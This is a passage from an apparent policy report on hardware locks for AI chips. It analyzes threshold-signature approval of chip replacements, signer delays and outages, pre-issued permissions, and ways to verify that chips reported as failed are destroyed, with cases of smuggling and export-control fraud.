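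A rule also cannot make a key holder sign. Even if the states agreed that a certain repair deserved approval, a government that held the only key could still withhold its signature. For operating licenses, Aarne and Petrie propose accepting a signature from any one of several major states, so that no one would lose the use of their chips unless all of those states refused. Applied to re-pairing, this would protect operators very well, but the most lenient state would set the standard for everyone, and each state could approve its own requests. Excluding the host state's signature would stop self-approval, but allies could still approve each other's requests as favors.

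Requiring the signer to publish each refusal and its reason, leaving out details that would expose a sensitive site, would also help. The signer could still withhold repair permissions as a sanction, but it would have to do so openly. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the same family of chip designs, Dalrymple (2025) similarly argues that the authority should have no secret way to shut down an owner's computations and should act only under disclosed policies.

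### Requiring several signers

Giving keys to several bodies avoids having to trust any one of them completely. With a threshold signature, a permission is valid only if at least k of n key holders take part, such as any three of five.

To require approval from k keyholders, the chip can count their separate signatures, as in Petrie and Aarne's update procedure, or each keyholder can have a share of one private key, and k of them together produce a single signature that the chip checks as usual. Separate signatures show who approved a change, while shares are simpler for the chip because it needs only one public key.

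The choice of k and n affects both reliability and security. Suppose that each of n signers is unreachable 1 percent of the time. The probability that at least m of them are unreachable at once is:

P = Σ (from i = m to n) C(n, i) × 0.01^i × 0.99^(n − i)

A k-of-n rule fails when at least n − k + 1 signers are unreachable. Under 3 of 5, this takes three simultaneous outages, which happens about 0.001 percent of the time, or five minutes a year. Under 2 of 2, a single outage is enough, so the rule fails about 2 percent of the time, or a week a year.

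The same formula gives the risk that a thief steals enough keys to forge a permission. If, for illustration, the thief has a 1 percent chance of stealing any given key within a year, that risk is P with m = k.

| Signatures needed | Too few signers reachable | Enough keys stolen within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 of 2 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 1 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
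| 5 of 5 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |

If any one of five signatures is enough, an operator almost never has to wait, but a thief needs to steal only one of the five keys. Requiring every signature makes theft harder, but Harack and colleagues point out that it gives every key holder a veto, and that destroying any one of the sites where the keys are kept would stop all future licenses. A majority rule such as 3 of 5 protects well against both theft and delay.

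Requiring a majority also makes it hard to sign two conflicting lists for the same group. Each list needs three of the five signatures, so at least one signer has to sign both. In general, if a list needs k of n signatures, at least 2k − n signers have to sign both. If honest signers never approve two different lists with the same group and version number, a conflict can arise only when at least one signer is dishonest or has lost control of its key. Under a 1-of-5 rule, two signers could each approve a different list without knowing about the other.

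All these figures assume the signers fail independently, which is optimistic. Five agencies might store their keys in the same model of security device, run the same software or rely on the same contractor. A 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a shared flaw exposing all the keys would raise the annual risk under 3 of 5 to about 0.1 percent, a hundred times the figure in the table. The signers should therefore use different equipment, software and staff.

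The signers also need independent information. If all five check a spare against a list of genuine chips that only the chipmaker maintains, the chipmaker can deceive them all by adding keys that belong to no locked chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that treaty parties keep separate key tables, which would guard against this. Inspectors from each party would record the public key of every accelerator as it left the production line, and a key that appeared in only one table would prompt an investigation. At 33 bytes per key, a table of ten million chips would take up 330 megabytes. The tables would reveal the chipmaker's exact production, but so would any treaty that tracked every chip.

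### Vetoes and allies

The formula covers accidents and thefts but not political refusals, which are not random. Suppose that the United States and an ally hold two of five keys, China and a partner hold two, and a neutral state holds the fifth. Neither side can approve or block a permission alone, so the neutral state decides every dispute between them. If three of the five holders were allies, they could approve or block any permission together.

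A state can veto a permission by itself only if it holds more than n − k of the keys, which here means at least three of the five. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, because the others could otherwise combine against them. The United States and China would then be back to something like 2 of 2. Backup keys would solve the problem of outages while letting each government keep its veto. If each government had three keys at different sites, and a permission needed any one key from each government, too few signers would be reachable only about 0.0002 percent of the time. The risk of theft would rise to about 0.09 percent, nine times that of plain 2 of 2.

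There is a good argument for dropping the veto on repairs but keeping it for larger changes. Wrongly approving a replacement leaves one accelerator unaccounted for, or eight if the technician swapped a whole board, and the cap still applies, whereas wrongly raising the cap could affect every group. Petrie and Aarne propose lighter approval for updates that only change a value within a set range, and more signatures for changes to the whole system. By the same principle, replacements could require three of five signers, mergers of groups four, and a higher cap all five. Requiring all five is less reliable, but that would hardly matter for a decision that can wait a few weeks.

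### Changing the signers

The right set of signers will probably change during the life of the chips. Dalrymple proposes that the quorum, the set of parties whose approval the chips require, should be able to change its own membership. A system could then begin with one state or a few and become more international later, without new hardware. For locked groups, the exporting state could sign alone until a treaty exists, and other governments could receive keys when they join it. Importing states would want more than a promise to share control, because a sole signer could keep the key to itself.

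The number of signers needed to change who the signers are matters as much as the number needed to approve a permission. If three of the five could make that change, they could immediately expel the other two. If all five had to agree, nobody could remove a signer whose key was lost or stolen. Requiring four would avoid both problems, although four governments could still expel the fifth.

Replacing signers also works differently under the two kinds of threshold signature. If the chips check separate signatures, every chip needs an update with the new signers' public keys, and a spare that has sat in a warehouse will accept the old signers until it gets one. If the holders share one private key, they can issue new shares without changing anything in the chips. But if at least k former holders kept their old shares, they could still sign together, so everyone would have to trust them to delete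 the shares.

Dalrymple would also let updates permanently restrict what later updates can do. Aarne and Petrie are skeptical of such restrictions in general, because a principle like "do not disadvantage particular states" is hard to express precisely enough for a chip to apply. Some promises that importing states would want are much simpler. For instance, the signers could permanently give up the power to cancel a valid membership list or to require unanimity for a one-for-one replacement.

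## How fast permissions must arrive and what happens during a delay

Requiring several signatures makes a permission harder to forge but can also delay it. How much delay an operator can accept depends on what is waiting for the permission.

| Request | What is waiting | Delay with little cost |
|---|---|---|
| A new list for a job that combines chips from different groups | All the chips reserved for the job | Seconds to minutes |
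| A standby from another group to replace a chip in a running job | All the other chips in the job | Seconds to minutes |
| A replacement after a physical repair | One group, or one missing chip if the group can run short | Hours |
| A split, merger or sale of groups | A planned project | Days |

### Seconds, hours or days

Scheduling is the most urgent case. If a cloud sends 2,000 requests a day for jobs that cross group boundaries, and each permission takes an hour to arrive, about 83 jobs are waiting at any time. At 48 chips per job, that ties up about 4,000 chips. The scheduler could request permission while a job is still in the queue, but it often can't predict which chips will be free. Dalrymple suggests chips could receive signed rule updates about every 10 minutes. If permissions arrived at that interval, a job would wait five minutes on average, which is a long delay for a ten-minute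 test but not for a week-long job.

Replacing a chip in a running job is nearly as urgent. On the cluster described in *SIGMA*, the average time to recover an interrupted job fell from 2.5 hours to about 10 minutes over five months. If the standby chip came from another locked group and permission to use it took an hour, the interruption would last about 70 minutes instead of 10. Using a standby from the same group avoids this delay.

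Physical repairs leave more time for a permission to arrive because the machine is already out of service. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at Google. A monitoring system takes a faulty machine offline, and a set of stress tests runs for many hours. Software then picks the part most likely to be faulty from more than 100 replaceable parts, a technician carries out the repair, and the machine is tested again. If it fails, the cycle repeats. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of 2 to 2.5 hours that every repaired machine must pass, which stresses the GPUs, the CPU and the links between chips.

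The link tests can't start until the permission arrives, since the fast links stay closed to a chip that isn't on the list. If the operator runs all the other tests first, a permission that arrives within an hour or so would add almost no delay. Delays are a bigger problem when the first replacement GPU doesn't fix the fault. The technician then tries another, which needs a second permission, so a signer that takes a day to respond each time adds two days to the repair.

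The signer could also start earlier. Operators often wait for outside servicing, and a signer that knew the replacement's public key could approve it while it was in transit. This works only if the permission doesn't have to contain a fresh random number from the new chip. As operators get faster, the signer's share of the delay grows. In *SIGMA*, the time to return a machine to service fell from 55 hours to 5, assuming a replacement was at hand. A one-day wait for permission would lengthen the old time by less than half but make the new one almost six times as long.

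Splits, mergers and sales take weeks to plan, so the owner can apply in advance. If the chips are going abroad, the export license will probably take longer than the re-pairing permission.

### The cost of waiting

Little's law, a result from the study of queues, gives the average number of requests waiting:

requests waiting = requests per day × days of waiting

The example fleet has 1,000 groups of 64 accelerators. If 5 percent of the accelerators need replacement each year, the fleet generates 8.8 requests a day. If permission takes one day to arrive, about nine requests are waiting at any time. If a group can't work while it is incomplete, 0.9 percent of the fleet is idle, or around 560 accelerators worth $30 million.

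With a 30-day wait, 263 requests are pending, which would idle 26 percent of groups if each came from a different group. Some groups would have two or more dead chips, so the share is closer to 23 percent. The table accounts for this overlap, and its last column assumes that a group with a dead chip keeps running on its remaining chips.

| Wait for each permission | Requests pending | Capacity lost if incomplete groups stop | Capacity lost if they run short |
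|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.4 | 0.04% | under 0.001% |
| 1 day | 9 | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 7 days | 61 | 6% | 0.1% |
| 30 days | 263 | 23% | 0.4% |
| 62 days | 544 | 42% | 0.8% |

A fleet that can keep running with chips missing loses less during a 30-day wait for permission than a fleet that can't loses in one day, so this ability matters more than the signer's speed.

Whether a locked group can keep running on its surviving chips depends on the software. Large models often use tensor parallelism, which divides each layer among closely linked GPUs, and one dead GPU normally stops the whole set. Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* that with sets of 64, the failure of 0.1 percent of GPUs can take 6 percent of a cluster out of use. Their method divides the layer among the surviving GPUs and gives that set less data to process, so its output falls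 roughly in proportion to the GPUs lost. In a prototype, the extra data handling slowed the healthy sets by less than 1 percent. They designed the method for jobs that span many sets, which have to keep pace with one another. A job inside one locked group would not have to keep pace with other sets, but its software would still have to support uneven division. If a program cuts each layer into 64 equal slices and only 63 chips remain, one chip has to process two slices while the other 62 wait.

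Replacing whole boards reduces the benefit. If a technician must remove an eight-GPU board before the operator can ask for permission, eight chips are missing during the wait, and the 30-day loss rises from 0.4 to 3.3 percent. The operator would do better to leave the old board in place, with seven GPUs still working, until the permission arrives. Waiting this way again rules out using a fresh random number from the new board.

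Arfeen and colleagues assume in a simulation that recovering from a hardware failure takes three to five days, which they think may be too optimistic. If waiting for the signer added another day, the outage would be 20 to 33 percent longer.

### How fast existing authorities respond

Computers already approve similar requests in seconds. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues the certificates websites use to prove their identity, signs millions a day without human review. Its servers set a task that only someone in control of the website can complete, check the result and issue the certificate. Chipmakers' attestation services also normally respond within seconds. A computer could do most of the checks for a re-pairing permission just as quickly, but it is harder to automate judging the evidence that the old chip is dead.

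Export licensing is far slower. In 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security processed about 30,500 applications in an average of 62 days each, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The average was 60 days in 2024. It was 38 days in 2023, according to a July 2026 letter to the bureau published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The letter attributes the delays partly to the Commerce Department's loss of about a fifth of its staff.

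Averages also hide long waits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Procedures for processing license applications* require the bureau to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, but the letter cites reports that the bureau has held some routine applications indefinitely. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, 56 percent of the technology exporters who responded reported average waits of more than 180 days. The survey received only 31 responses, and companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. Industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* show that licenses for chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. Britain's own licensing is faster. The UK government's *Strategic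 export controls commentary* reports that 55 to 66 percent of standard applications closed in early 2026 took no more than 20 working days, depending on which of two computer systems handled them.

Licensing officers have to judge who a buyer is and what the buyer will do with the goods, whereas a signer mostly compares keys and lists. The 62-day average therefore doesn't predict how long re-pairing approvals would take, but it is a reason not to send repairs through a licensing office. Ten fleets like the example, with 640,000 accelerators in all, would send 32,000 requests a year, more than the bureau's entire caseload in 2025. The bureau can expedite some applications, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), a trade law firm, says this is for exports that are urgent for national security or the safety of life and property. A broken GPU in a commercial data center would rarely qualify.

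Even an office that answers immediately causes delays if it closes at night. If staff work from nine to five on weekdays, a request that arrives at a random time waits an average of about 15 hours for the office to open. In the example fleet, five or six requests would be waiting on average. A duty officer or automatic approval would avoid these delays.

Inspectors could visit within a day or two, but the main obstacle is that they couldn't visit often enough. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that many countries have with the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspectors can enter a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. These periods limit how much warning the host gets and don't oblige the agency to come when an operator asks. The New START nuclear treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each per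 year. The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks on the use of exported goods across 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, while the example fleet alone needs 3,200 replacements a year. Inspectors could check a sample of repairs afterward, but operators can't wait for a visit each time they need a routine permission.

### When the signer is unreachable

Signers can also stop working. The US government shutdown in late 2025 lasted 43 days and slowed license reviews at the Commerce Department and its partner agencies. Threshold signatures still work when one or two signers are missing, but not when most of them stop signing because of a dispute.

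Such an outage does the most harm when chips need regular approval to keep running. If chips under Petrie's offline licensing scheme needed a new license every week, the whole fleet would halt within a week after the signer went offline. With renewal dates spread evenly, the fleet would lose about 92 percent of its computing time during a 43-day outage. Some chips would stop sooner because, in Petrie's simplest version, a chip loses the rest of its license when it powers off. An attacker could also shut down every data center in the system by keeping the signer offline.

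Chips could store several licenses, as Petrie suggests, and six or seven would cover the 43 days. But the authority would then no longer be able to stop the chips quickly, which is the reason for short licenses. Petrie and Aarne's version of the irrevocable fallback rules would let a chip keep running at reduced speed. The speed is hard to choose because a fast fallback weakens the controls and a very slow one is almost the same as stopping. They also warn that nobody could fix a security flaw in the fallback without the owner's cooperation.

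A chip that keeps its old membership list does much better. After 43 days without a signer, the example fleet would have 377 dead accelerators. About 31 percent of its groups would be incomplete, but if those groups could run without their dead members, the fleet would have lost only 0.6 percent of its capacity. After the outage, a signer that could handle 20 requests a day would need about 34 days to clear the backlog, because nearly nine new requests would arrive each day.

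Keeping the old list doesn't weaken the cap, because no group can grow while the signer is unavailable. The best argument for expiring licenses concerns theft and diversion. Aarne and Petrie note that a government could secretly divert chips and report them missing, and that denying licenses to those chips would restore other countries' confidence. A stolen group with a permanent list would keep working as a cluster of 64. That seems acceptable for a lock meant only to prevent larger clusters, since a permanent list also lets groups keep working through an outage.

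### Permissions issued in advance

Operators could keep repairing their groups during an outage if the signer had issued some permissions beforehand. The average group of 64 has m = 64 × 0.05 × 30/365 ≈ 0.263 failures in 30 days. If failures are independent, the probability that a group has more failures than its s pre-issued permissions is:

P = 1 − Σ (from k = 0 to s) e^(−m) × m^k / k!

| Pre-issued permissions per group | Groups that run out within 30 days | Expected number among 1,000 groups |
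|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 231 |
| 1 | 2.9% | 29 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.02% | fewer than 1 |

Two permissions are therefore enough for nearly every group, but a bad month would require more. Arfeen and colleagues cite a cluster of 16,000 A100 GPUs whose failure rate varied sevenfold over time. At seven times the assumed rate, 28 percent of groups would use up both permissions within 30 days, and each group would need six for about the same protection.

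Issuing two permissions for each of 1,000 groups makes 2,000, but the fleet is expected to need only 263, and an operator could hoard the rest. A fleet-wide limit of about 300 replacements would reduce the excess and still be enough roughly 99 percent of the time. A sealed signing device in the data center could enforce both the per-group and fleet-wide limits.

A pre-issued permission can't contain a complete membership list, because nobody knows in advance which chip will fail. It could let the group remove any one member and add one chip from a named pool of spares. With 300 spares at 33 bytes per key, the pool's list would be about 10 kilobytes. All groups could share the pool if chips accepted only spares that had never belonged to a group, so that each spare could join only one. Otherwise the operator could move one spare from group to group while the signer couldn't update its records.

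The operator could also tell half the group that chip 17 had died and the other half that chip 18 had. The two halves would then hold different lists and refuse to connect, so neither could exceed the cap. But the signer would have to make sure all members agreed on one list before issuing the next permission. It would also have to rely on version numbers and expiry dates instead of random challenges.

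### IBM's backup records

IBM has sold emergency capacity on similar terms for its mainframes, the large computers that banks and governments use for critical records. A mainframe can contain processors that its owner has not paid to use. IBM's *Capacity on Demand User's Guide* (2025) describes Capacity Backup records, which IBM can install before shipping the machine. If another of the customer's mainframes fails, the customer activates the record to turn on the extra processors, without placing a new order with IBM.

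Each record allows one real activation of up to 90 days, after which the machine turns the extra processors off. The customer must order a replenishment before using the record again. Records expire, though customers can extend them to as much as five years. Separate 10-day activations, one for each year purchased, let customers rehearse an emergency without using up the real activation.

IBM's contract terms for US federal customers (2023) define an emergency as an unforeseeable event that causes the unavoidable loss of substantially all of a machine's capacity. A record is valid for only one serial number and one country. IBM can check how the customer used it, and a customer that breaks the terms must buy the capacity permanently at full market price.

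The 90-day limit would suit locked groups. A pre-issued replacement could be provisional, so that the group would drop the new chip after 90 days unless the signer confirmed the change. The signer could then examine the evidence without delaying the repair, and a false report would give the operator only temporary use of the extra chip. Rehearsals would also be useful because they could reveal permissions that don't work before an outage.

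However, IBM's record only activates processors that are already in the machine, so IBM does not have to account for a chip that has left it. IBM also relies partly on contracts and bills, which are a reasonable deterrent for a bank but a much weaker one for a government that wants a larger AI cluster.

### Disconnected and secret sites

Some military and intelligence data centers have no connection to outside networks. Petrie suggests that their operators could collect the chips' identities and send license requests from another computer, by email or through a web portal. A re-pairing request could be sent the same way, and a courier could carry the permission back in. But if the permission had to match random numbers that the chips discard when they lose power, a reboot while the courier was away would void the request.

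Secrecy is a harder problem than speed. Anyone who knows the number of requests per day and the annual failure rate can estimate the size of a site:

number of accelerators = requests per day × 365 ÷ annual failure rate

At a 5 percent annual failure rate, 263 requests in a month imply about 64,000 accelerators, plus or minus roughly 12 percent for chance. An observer who knows only that the failure rate is between 1 and 10 percent would estimate between 32,000 and 320,000. A signer that kept a register of every chip would already know the number, but the timing of requests could still reveal new equipment, a bad batch of chips or a period of heavy use.

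Sending all requests once a month would hide their timing but add an average wait of about 15 days, leaving 12 percent of groups incomplete at any time. That is tolerable if groups can run with chips missing, since the missing chips are only 0.2 percent of the total. IBM accepts monthly reports from disconnected machines in a related program that lets customers shift mainframe capacity between sites. Customers export the records from these machines and upload them, while machines connected to IBM report each change within 24 hours.

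Pre-issued permissions would reveal even less. Petrie and Aarne propose delivering licenses through a data diode, a device that physically limits data flow to one direction. A signer could send the same number of permissions through it each month, whether or not the site needed them, and the site would not have to send out any requests.

Eventually the signer needs some report of what happened to the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that sensitive sites could release only minimal, verifiable statements of compliance. For a locked group, such a statement might confirm that every group was within the cap and that the site had not exceeded its replacement limit, without naming any chips. The signer's register would then be out of date for that site, so a trusted device inside the site would have to keep the detailed record and prevent any chip from counting toward two groups.

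## Checking that chips reported as failed are really out of use

The simplest way to abuse re-pairing is to lie about a failure. An operator reports a working or repairable accelerator as dead, installs a replacement using a valid permission, and keeps both. The surviving chips cannot detect this. The group still has 64 members, so it stays within the cap, but the operator has a 65th accelerator that the signer believes is scrap.

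### What a retained chip could do

A retained chip cannot rejoin its old group, whose members now hold a newer list. It would need a permission to join another group, and the signer would refuse because its register lists the chip as dead. Retained chips from separate repairs hold different versions of the list, so they cannot open fast links to one another. But each can still work alone, and a B200's 192 gigabytes of memory is enough to run a model with tens of billions of parameters for paying customers. Eight chips removed together on one board are more useful, because they hold the same old list and can still work as a fast cluster.

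The signer could stop a retained chip if chips needed regular permission to run. Under Petrie's offline licensing, a chip reported as dead would receive no more licenses and would halt within about a week. However, every other chip would also depend on the signer to keep running. Ansari lists such usage allowances among the mechanisms that lack working prototypes, and cites an estimate that they would need another four years after development to become widespread.

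*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) notes that Nvidia's current location software cannot disable a chip and appears to work only on Blackwell-class chips. A location report from a supposedly dead chip would be strong evidence of fraud, but the operator could prevent one by keeping the chip offline. The signer would learn nothing from the missing report, since a dead chip wouldn't send one either.

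A milder rule could disable most retained chips without giving the signer a way to stop a data center. Each chip could be designed to run at full speed only after authenticating at least half the members on its list. A single retained chip would fail this test because the surviving chips would reject its authentication attempts. A retained board of eight chips from a group of 64 would also fail, because those chips could authenticate only one another. An honest group could keep working until it had lost more than half its members, which would take more than 13 years at a 5 percent annual failure rate. The rule would inconvenience technicians, who could no longer fully test a chip by itself on a workbench.

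### Repair and resale in China

An operator can also gain a chip by reporting a real failure and then having the chip repaired. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) describes about a dozen small companies that offered to repair chips the United States has barred from sale to China, mostly H100s. One in Shenzhen repaired up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month, and another said it could repair up to 200. Together, these two could repair as many as 8,400 chips a year, more than twice the number of replacements that the example fleet of 1,000 groups needs.

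The repairs were cheap. The larger company charged $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU, and the other charged about 10 percent of the original selling price. The repairs also covered GPU memory faults, the most common hardware cause of interruptions in Meta's recent data. Someone else may therefore find it worthwhile to repair a chip that its operator considers dead.

Breaking a circuit board beyond repair is not enough to put its chip out of use. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) describes independent Chinese repair shops that salvage silicon from the dead boards of banned GPUs.

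Prices in China show how much a hidden chip might sell for. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June 2026 that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price to as much as $82,000. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that in November, servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips were on sale for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price. That is about $425,000 per GPU, with the usual eight per server. These chips have no lock on their links, so an accelerator that could only work alone would probably sell for much less, but the seller would have paid nothing extra for it.

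### Why failure statistics are weak evidence

A signer could try to catch false reports by counting them. The example fleet needs 3,200 replacements in an average year. If failures are independent, the standard deviation of the yearly total is about √3,200, or 57. If the signer investigates only when the total is more than three standard deviations above the average, or about 3,370 reports, an honest operator would face an investigation about once in 700 years.

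But this threshold allows a lot of cheating. An operator that added 170 false reports every year would escape investigation in about half of those years, and one that added 100 would be investigated in only about 11 percent of them. Real failures also come in clusters, so the signer would have to allow for even more variation.

Errors in the assumed failure rate matter more. If the true rate is 4 percent and the signer assumes 5 percent, the operator can report 640 failures a year that never happened, and its total will still look normal. Those 640 accelerators could form ten groups of 64. The table compares the two effects for fleets of different sizes.

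| Accelerators in the fleet | Expected failures per year at 5% | False reports within three standard deviations | False reports hidden by a one-point error in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 320 | 54 | 64 |
| 64,000 | 3,200 | 170 | 640 |
| 640,000 | 32,000 | 537 | 6,400 |

In larger fleets, chance variation becomes less important relative to the number of failures, but an error in the rate does not.

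An error of one percentage point in the assumed failure rate would be small, because published estimates vary widely. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) collected estimates of annual GPU failure rates that ranged from 0.92 percent, based on Nvidia's specification for the A100, to about 28 percent, based on a study of an older supercomputer. In the example fleet, that range corresponds to between 590 and 17,900 failures a year. The specification for the supercomputer's GPUs implied an average of 16 years between failures, but the study found about three. Meta's more recent data suggest a narrower range that still spans several percentage points.

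The signer could replace the assumed failure rate with one based on the operator's own history. But if an operator exaggerated from the first day, that rate would include its false reports. Comparing operators with the same hardware would help, although honest operators can differ too. BNN Bloomberg's sources said that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on how heavily its owner uses it and how well they maintain it.

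Statistics can still help decide whom to inspect first. They cannot show that a particular chip is dead, so the signer needs evidence from the old parts.

### The US rule for replacement parts

US export law already has a one-for-one rule for replacements. License Exception RPL lets companies export replacement parts without applying for a new license, on conditions that appear in eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*, the online text of the regulation. As of August 2026, the main conditions were:

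- The exporter sends one new part for each old one.
- The original equipment left the United States lawfully, and nobody has violated the conditions of its authorization.
- Somebody destroys the old part abroad or promptly returns it to the supplier.
- The new part does not improve the equipment's performance.
- The exporter does not send parts abroad as spares for future use, except to replenish a stock that the government authorized with the original equipment.

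Under the last condition, a shared pool of 300 spares for pre-issued permissions would need approval at the time of the original sale. Replacements under the exception could then keep the pool full. The government can also exclude a sale from the exception by stating in the original license that any later replacement needs its own license.

In July 2026, the exception was one of the few that exporters could still use to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China and other restricted destinations, according to eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions*. The Commerce Department has since amended the part of the regulations that contains both the exception and the restrictions on its use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. Its summary covers remote access, exports to five more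 countries and chip manufacturing, but mentions no change to replacement parts, so RPL probably still covers AI chips.

The exception requires lawful export, so it does not cover smuggled chips. BNN Bloomberg reported that Nvidia could not legally repair or replace restricted products in China, which is why independent companies do this work.

For a lock, RPL's main weakness is that an exporter can rely on the old part's destruction abroad without an official or anyone else having to witness it. The regulation requires exporters to keep a certificate of destruction or return for certain military items and security-screening equipment, but not for AI chips.

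A one-for-one rule for locked groups would need to be stricter. The permission should identify the old chip by its public key, and someone independent of the operator should receive the chip or watch it being destroyed. This need not delay the repair if the replacement stays provisional until the register shows what happened to the old chip.

### Dummy servers

Inspectors also need to be sure they are looking at the right hardware. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. The prosecutors alleged that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their final user (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*).

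According to the prosecutors, the conspirators put thousands of non-working replicas where the company was supposedly storing its servers. The manufacturer audited the company in August 2025, after the real servers had gone to China. The conspirators allegedly reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded two men preparing them, and the prosecutors say the men used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers.

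One of the three, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea does not prove every detail of the indictment. Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third man has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Super Micro is not a defendant.

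An inspector could detect replicas of working accelerators by sending each chip a random challenge, since a replica has no private key to sign the answer. But a dead accelerator may also be unable to answer, so an inspector checking failed parts may have only their labels and appearance to go on. An operator could buy a broken GPU as scrap, put a working chip's serial number on it and hand it over as that chip.

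Inspectors should therefore read a part's identity from the silicon whenever they can. The manufacturer might be able to power only the small security component that holds the private key, even if the rest of the chip is dead. It could also photograph distinctive marks on each chip at the factory and compare them later. If neither method works, the signer could record the part as unverified and limit how many unverified parts it accepts from each operator. Without that limit, an operator could burn out the security component of every scrap chip it hands in.

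### How many parts to check

Checking a random sample can reveal large-scale cheating with little work. CNAS proposed random checks to detect smuggling among working chips, and its formula applies equally well to failed ones. To find at least one missing part with probability p, the number of checks needed is about:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

S is the number of parts that should exist, and N is the number missing. In CNAS's example, 229 checks give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip if smugglers have taken 10,000 out of a million.

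Suppose the operator of the example fleet adds 170 false reports to 3,200 real ones and has no part to show for any of them. Then 170 of 3,370 parts are missing, and the formula gives 58 checks for 95 percent confidence. With 60 checks, the chance of finding at least one missing part is:

1 − (1 − 170/3,370)^60 ≈ 95%

The table shows how this changes with the number of false reports, given that an inspector would not check the same part twice.

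| False reports added to 3,200 real ones | Chance that 60 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | about 830 |
| 50 | 61% | 188 |
| 170 | over 95% | 58 |
| 640 | over 99.9% | 17 |

A sample of 60 is therefore a good defense against an operator trying to build up several groups' worth of chips. It works poorly against an operator that keeps ten, but the signer could probably tolerate that number.

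The sample works only if the operator reports its failed parts before the signer chooses which ones to check, and then has too little time to find substitutes. CNAS suggested choosing chips every two weeks and requiring owners to mail them in at short notice. For the example fleet, that would mean two or three parts out of about 123 each time. The operator would have to keep every failed part until the signer had made its choice, because a shredded part can't be checked.

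If an honest operator carelessly loses 1 percent of its failed accelerators, a sample of 60 will find at least one missing about 45 percent of the time. One missing accelerator should therefore lead to a full count before any penalty. The signer could then withhold one replacement for each accelerator still missing, so the operator gains nothing whether it lost the accelerator or hid it.

When parts can leave the site, the signer could check all of them. CNAS estimated that shipping a GPU within a continent costs about $50, that handling costs another $50 on top of salaries, and that an inspection takes under ten minutes. At those rates, inspecting 3,200 parts a year would take about 530 hours and cost about $320,000 before salaries, the price of six new accelerators. Identifying dead chips would take longer than scanning working ones, and whole boards cost more to ship. But the operator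 doesn't need the dead parts, so these inspections wouldn't require the stock of substitutes that CNAS's plan needed for the working chips it borrowed.

### Parts that hold secrets

Some operators will refuse to send failed parts away because the parts may hold secrets. An AI company might worry about its model's parameters, and a military operator about almost anything that leaves a classified building. Companies already have similar concerns about storage. Dell, for example, sells a service that lets customers keep failed hard drives they would otherwise have to return under warranty.

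The concern is weaker for accelerators than for hard drives, because the high-bandwidth memory that holds a model's parameters loses its contents soon after the power goes off. But a GPU board can contain permanent memory for firmware and settings, and an operator may not be able to confirm that a broken board has erased it. Spyware in a GPU's firmware could also have saved data there. A military operator is unlikely to accept assurances about this from a foreign inspector or chipmaker.

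The usual way to confirm that a failed chip is out of use is to destroy it on site while an inspector watches. American and Soviet inspectors did the same under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, watching each other's governments destroy 2,692 missiles by 1991. An accelerator is much easier to destroy. The inspector would first verify its identity, then watch the operator's staff grind up the silicon, because a repair shop could move an intact chip to another board. Both sides would sign a record, and the signer would change the chip's status to destroyed. No part that could hold data would leave the building.

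The inspector could visit quarterly instead of after every failure. About 800 failed accelerators would accumulate between visits. At each visit, the inspector could verify the identities of 15 chosen at random, or 60 over the year, and then watch the staff destroy all 800. This would give about the same chance of detecting 170 false reports as checking 60 parts by mail.

The operator must also be kept from taking parts out of storage and repairing them between visits. Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear safeguards do, because complete protection against a determined state is unrealistic. A storage container could follow this principle, with a slot that lets technicians put parts in but not take them out, and a numbered seal that the inspector checks at each visit. If the seal is broken, the inspector could verify all 800 parts instead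 of 15.

Destroying failed chips is expensive when technicians replace whole boards. If the operator destroyed an eight-GPU board for each of the 3,200 failures, it would also destroy 22,400 working GPUs a year, worth about $1.2 billion at roughly $54,000 each. A secret site would therefore need staff who can remove one dead GPU from its board so that the other seven can return to service.

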